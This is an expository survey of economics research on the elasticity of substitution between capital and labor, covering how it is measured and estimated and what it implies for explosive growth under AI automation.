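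Trammell and Korinek's revision describes how labor could stop being the bottleneck before automation is complete. Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed in 2024 that if automation outpaces capital accumulation, there is too little capital for all the tasks machines could do. People and machines then work on the same tasks, so they are perfect substitutes at the margin. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, wages first rise and then fall.

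Jones and Tonetti support a low elasticity between tasks by noting that computers' share of business income in the United States has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. They also estimate that since 1950 machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. This estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge when machines took them over. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

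Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines and better machines help produce new ideas. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per head in 2060 is 13 percent above its current trend. If they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. These figures come from a March 2026 draft. In May, the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) showed a faster version of the second scenario, with growth of 13 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released another version of the paper in November.

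The slow scenario is slow mainly because growth takes longer to accelerate. Jones and Tonetti calculate an index of how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another, and growth explodes when the index exceeds one. It is 2.06 in the fast scenario and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year if the share of tasks done by humans approaches but never reaches zero.

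### The dispute over explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) weigh the arguments for and against world growth accelerating roughly tenfold. They argue that it could happen because AI workers, unlike people, can multiply as fast as investment allows, and because rapid automation would itself bring a large burst of output. They also examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks could still prevent it.

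In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. The post argues that the elasticity between tasks will stop mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. Growth also takes off in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines can do everything, so this part of the dispute is about timing. But Bayesian Investor also expects energy to be among the next weak links. How far an energy shortage slows growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy, so an elasticity would still matter, as it does for land.

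Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline and make no prediction for 2080 or 2100. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario exceeds that baseline well before 2040, while growth in the slow scenario stays below it past 2075.

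## What the data say about the elasticity and its link to growth

To test the hypothesis, an economist has to measure σ and separate its effect on growth from everything else that makes countries grow at different rates. Few studies have attempted both.

### Direct tests

Yuhn (1991) found that σ was well below one in the United States and close to one in South Korea, which was growing much faster. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to show that the higher σ caused the faster growth. According to Mallick, Yuhn attributed Korea's high σ to a government policy of keeping capital goods artificially cheap, but that policy would also have encouraged investment directly. Yuhn also reported that income in Korea had shifted toward capital. With σ near one, capital accumulation alone would hardly have changed the income shares, so technical change probably favored capital.

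To test the hypothesis, Mallick first fitted a normalized CES function to the output, capital and workforce of each of 90 countries between 1950 and 2000. The average σ was 0.34, compared with 0.64 in the United States. Only eight countries had a σ above one, five of them in East Asia, and Hong Kong had the highest, at 2.18. Mallick then regressed the growth of income per head on σ and other likely causes of growth, such as geography, initial income, schooling, investment, openness to trade and political institutions.

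With all these controls, the coefficient on σ was 1.83, so a country whose σ is 0.1 higher grows about 0.18 percentage points a year faster. The average σ was 0.74 in East Asia and 0.28 in sub-Saharan Africa. This difference would account for 0.85 points of the 2.79-point gap in their growth rates, or about 30 percent. These figures come from a 2006 draft. In the published 2012 version, Mallick put the contribution at a fifth to a quarter.

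Effects of this size are possible in theory. Suppose two economies have the East Asian and African averages of σ and a baseline capital share of one third. If capital per worker triples in both over 40 years, the normalized CES function implies that the economy with the East Asian σ grows 0.4 percentage points a year faster. The difference is 1.1 points if capital per worker rises tenfold, and almost zero if it barely rises. A low σ therefore cannot explain slow growth in countries that accumulated little capital, and a regression that gives σ the same effect everywhere fits the theory only loosely.

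A more serious problem is that Mallick estimated σ from the same output figures that determine the growth rate, assuming that productivity changes at a constant rate. If war or debt brought an economy to a standstill in the 1980s while its capital stock kept growing, the stagnation would look like strongly diminishing returns to capital, so the slow growth would itself cause a low estimate of σ.

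Mallick tried to correct for errors in the estimated σ with two instruments, the percentage of workers in unions and government consumption as a share of GDP. An instrument should be related to σ and affect growth only through σ. Mallick's checks showed that in several cases the instruments predicted σ only weakly, and Mallick used an estimator designed for weak instruments. That estimator does not help if the instruments affect growth directly, and economists have long argued that government spending does. The two instruments passed a test of whether they are consistent with each other, but they could pass it even if both were invalid in the same way.

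The correlation is fairly robust. The coefficient ranged from 0.51 to 2.25 across the 128 combinations of control variables that Mallick tried, and was significant at the 5 percent level in 82 percent of them. But the design cannot show that a high σ caused the growth.

In separate work, Mallick calibrated upper and lower thresholds of σ for individual countries. No country's estimated σ exceeded the upper threshold, above which capital accumulation alone would sustain growth. This is unsurprising, because such growth requires a σ above one, and 82 of the 90 estimates don't meet that condition. Several countries, mainly in Africa, were below the lower threshold, where income per head would keep falling without technical progress. This result is less secure, because many of the individual estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

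### Why σ is hard to measure

Even with perfect data on output, inputs and incomes, technical progress can look like substitution. In the CES function with capital-augmenting technology A and labor-augmenting technology B, the ratio of capital income to labor income is

π/(1 − π) = (AK/BL)^ρ

Economists observe the income shares and K/L, but not A/B. Suppose capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year and the shares stay constant. Then σ could equal one, but any other σ fits equally well if B grows 2 percentage points a year faster than A, because AK/BL then stays constant. More generally, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that the record of a single economy is compatible with any σ unless the economist assumes something about technical progress, as Stewart explains in *Normalized CES Supply Systems*.

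For example, Mallick cites several economists who blamed the Soviet economy's slowdown on a very low σ, which made the return on capital fall quickly as the country accumulated more of it. Slower technical progress could have produced similar data.

Many older studies assumed neutral progress, which raises the productivity of capital and labor equally. Where capital per worker rises and income shares are stable, this assumption by itself pushes the estimated elasticity toward one. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, suggest that this bias may explain why economists long believed that the American economy was Cobb–Douglas. Mallick's estimates for the 90 countries also assume neutral progress.

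Klump and his coauthors instead jointly estimated a normalized production function and two conditions, one linking wages to the marginal product of labor and a similar one for capital. The same σ had to fit all three equations. They also let A and B grow at different rates, which could speed up or slow down over time. For the United States from 1953 to 1998, they found a σ between 0.5 and 0.7. Labor-augmenting technology grew at an almost constant rate, while the growth of capital-augmenting technology faded.

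Stewart repeated the analysis with different software and estimated σ at 0.546, compared with the original 0.556. A statistical test firmly rejected the Cobb–Douglas case (σ = 1), but some versions of the model have a second solution close to that value. When A and B must grow at constant rates, the second solution, at 0.998, fits the data better than the one at 0.509. Stewart considers it spurious because the equations break down at exactly σ = 1 and the fit behaves erratically nearby.

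The 1978 theorem still applies to this approach. The approach replaces the assumption of neutral progress with a weaker one, that A and B follow smooth paths of a particular mathematical form.

### Estimates from different methods

Cross-country comparisons give some of the highest values. In *A Cross-Country Empirical Investigation of the Aggregate Production Function Specification*, Duffy and Papageorgiou (2000) fitted one CES function to 82 countries and found a σ significantly above one. With labor measured as the number of workers, their highest estimate was 2.3, from a version that assumes all countries have the same initial productivity. If rich countries have better technology as well as more capital, this version attributes the effect of both to capital, which makes diminishing returns look weak. When Duffy and Papageorgiou let productivity levels differ, the corresponding estimate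 fell to 1.2, although simplified versions of the model gave 1.4 to 1.5 under either assumption. With labor adjusted for years of schooling, the same change raised the estimate from 1.6 to 3.2, but the higher figure is imprecise, and Duffy and Papageorgiou have less confidence in their full-sample results for adjusted labor.

They also divided the countries by initial capital per worker, again adjusting labor for schooling. The estimated σ was about 1.09 in the richest group and about 0.83 in the poorest, but both estimates differed from one only at the 10 percent significance level. The results for the two middle groups were implausible or inconclusive.

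Even the high estimates for the full sample do not imply unbounded growth. With average saving of 17 percent, depreciation of 6 percent and labor force growth of 2.2 percent, unbounded growth would require output per unit of capital to stay above 0.48. Duffy and Papageorgiou's estimates imply a floor of only 0.32 to 0.40.

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), used data on individual factories to estimate σ for American manufacturing as a whole. They added two effects of a rise in wages: each factory replaces some labor with capital, and factories that use little labor gain business from those that use a lot. Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick (2017) used data on American industries and filtered out short-run fluctuations, because firms need time to change their equipment.

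In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared long-run trends across countries and found that labor's share of income fell more where the price of investment goods fell faster, as expected if σ is above one.

| Method | Study | Data | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function for many countries | Duffy and Papageorgiou | 82 countries, 1960–87 | 1.2–2.3 (labor not adjusted for schooling) |
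| Joint estimation with biased technical progress | Klump and colleagues | United States, 1953–98 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Factories added up | Oberfield and Raval | US manufacturing since the 1970s | 0.5–0.7 |
| Long-run changes within industries | Chirinko and Mallick | 35 US industries, 1960–2005 | 0.4 |
| Trends in investment prices | Karabarbounis and Neiman | 59 countries, 1975–2012 | about 1.25 |

The largest survey of such results, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They attribute this high average to publication bias, the use of differences between countries, and the omission of the condition that links the price of capital to its marginal product. They calculate that the average would be 0.3 without these problems. According to *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?*, the Czech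 National Bank's summary of this research, the publication bias is a preference for estimates close to one.

The 0.3 figure is a prediction of what studies without these problems would find, so it depends on the authors' judgment about which methods are sound. Another meta-analysis, by Knoblach and coauthors, put the long-run elasticity for the American economy higher, at 0.45 to 0.87. It used 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, according to Kemnitz and Knoblach's *Endogenous Sigma-Augmenting Technological Change* (2020). Both results are below one, and the estimates above one in the table rely on differences between countries.

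*The Factor Bias of External Inputs* (Ruzic 2026) offers another explanation for the disagreement. Firms also buy materials, services and imports, and these displace labor more than capital. In American data for 1963–2016, the ratio of capital to labor responds 40 to 80 percent more strongly to the price of labor than to the price of capital. In a model with only two inputs, the responses would be equal, so studies that leave out the other inputs can get different values of σ depending on which price they use.

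### Whether σ changes over time

Mallick surveys factors that economists have suggested might raise an economy's σ, including weaker unions, lower inflation, more open trade and fewer regulatory barriers to changing the mix of capital and labor. Two older studies, of American and Canadian industries, found a lower σ where unions were strong.

In Kemnitz and Knoblach's model, σ rises because firms pay for research that may lead to production methods with a higher σ. Each success raises the income level at which the economy eventually settles. The incentive to search fades once capital is plentiful, so the number of discoveries is finite and growth still stops. σ always stays below one.

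The evidence that σ is rising comes from the American meta-analysis, where estimates from more recent data are higher, by 0.03 to 0.05 per decade. At that pace, σ would take roughly 70 to 120 years to rise from 0.66, the middle of the 0.45 to 0.87 range, to one.

Other work on the United States finds a decline in σ instead. According to *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, σ was stable at about 0.8 to 0.9 from 1948 to the 1980s and has declined since. Oberfield and Raval also found a slight decline in the elasticity for manufacturing since 1970. A changing σ is even harder than a constant one to distinguish from biased technical progress, so the direction of the trend remains uncertain.

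Feder (2025), in *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change*, estimated how much changes in σ contributed to output in 32 OECD countries between 1994 and 2019. On average across countries and years, these changes raised GDP by only 1.3 percent relative to what it would have been had σ stayed at its 1994 level, while changes in the relative importance of capital and labor in production raised it by 41 percent. Changes in σ contributed more in Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and their contribution was growing in Australia, Japan and the United States.

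The theory predicts a small effect for economies that have not moved far from their baseline in 25 years. But Feder's method is a form of accounting and does not identify causes. Feder acknowledges that its measure of technological change may also include shifts between industries or changes in policy. Feder had to exclude six OECD countries because their calculated σ was negative in some years, which is impossible in this model.

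The closest evidence on AI concerns computers and software. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian (2026) separates traditional capital from information technology and intellectual property, which includes software and research. Jerbashian finds that information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a gross complement. The overall σ is below one but rising. The data cover nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, before generative AI was widely used.

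These results show how an economy's σ could rise toward one without any machine becoming a better substitute for workers. If software makes up a growing share of the capital stock, the average elasticity moves toward the higher elasticity of software.

### Looking for signs of an acceleration

In the 2021 article that presents the two-step model of AI and growth, Nordhaus also proposed tests for whether an acceleration is approaching. If σ is above one and capital keeps becoming more plentiful, capital's share of income should rise and growth should speed up. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising in the United States. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and most of the other tests were negative too. The two shares were rising so slowly that extrapolating them put the acceleration on the order of a century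 away.

Later data give a similar picture. *The Elasticity of Aggregate Output with Respect to Capital and Labor* (Vollrath, 2024) estimates the percentage by which American output rises when capital grows by one percent, which equals the capital share under perfect competition. This percentage was between 0.19 and 0.32 in 1948–1995 and between 0.24 and 0.37 in 1996–2018. The increase is modest, and the two ranges overlap. Jones and Tonetti's figures for computers give less support for an acceleration, since computers' share of American business income has fallen since 2000. Feder found that neutral technical progress contributed little to GDP in OECD countries up to 2019, and that in many of them the contribution was negative.

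A rising capital share is also weak evidence that σ exceeds one. Suppose capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year. With σ = 2 and neutral progress, capital income rises by 1 percent a year relative to labor income. It rises at the same rate with σ = 0.5 if labor-augmenting technology improves 3 percentage points a year faster than capital-augmenting technology. Higher profit margins can also reduce labor's share without any change in σ.

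Any of these tests could fail to give early warning of machines that can do all work. In Trammell and Korinek's robot model, an economist would measure σ = 1 and a constant capital share in every year before robots became profitable, no matter how good the data were.

Past estimates describe how firms substituted between the machines and workers they had, and no economy has operated with almost no labor. Modelers still have to choose a value for σ. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, starts from the range of 0.45 to 0.87 and arrives at a substitution parameter of −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Its uncertainty range stops at −0.2 so that labor inputs always remain gross complements. Historical data are a reasonable guide to how strongly the work people still do limits output, but not to how much of that work machines will eventually take over.
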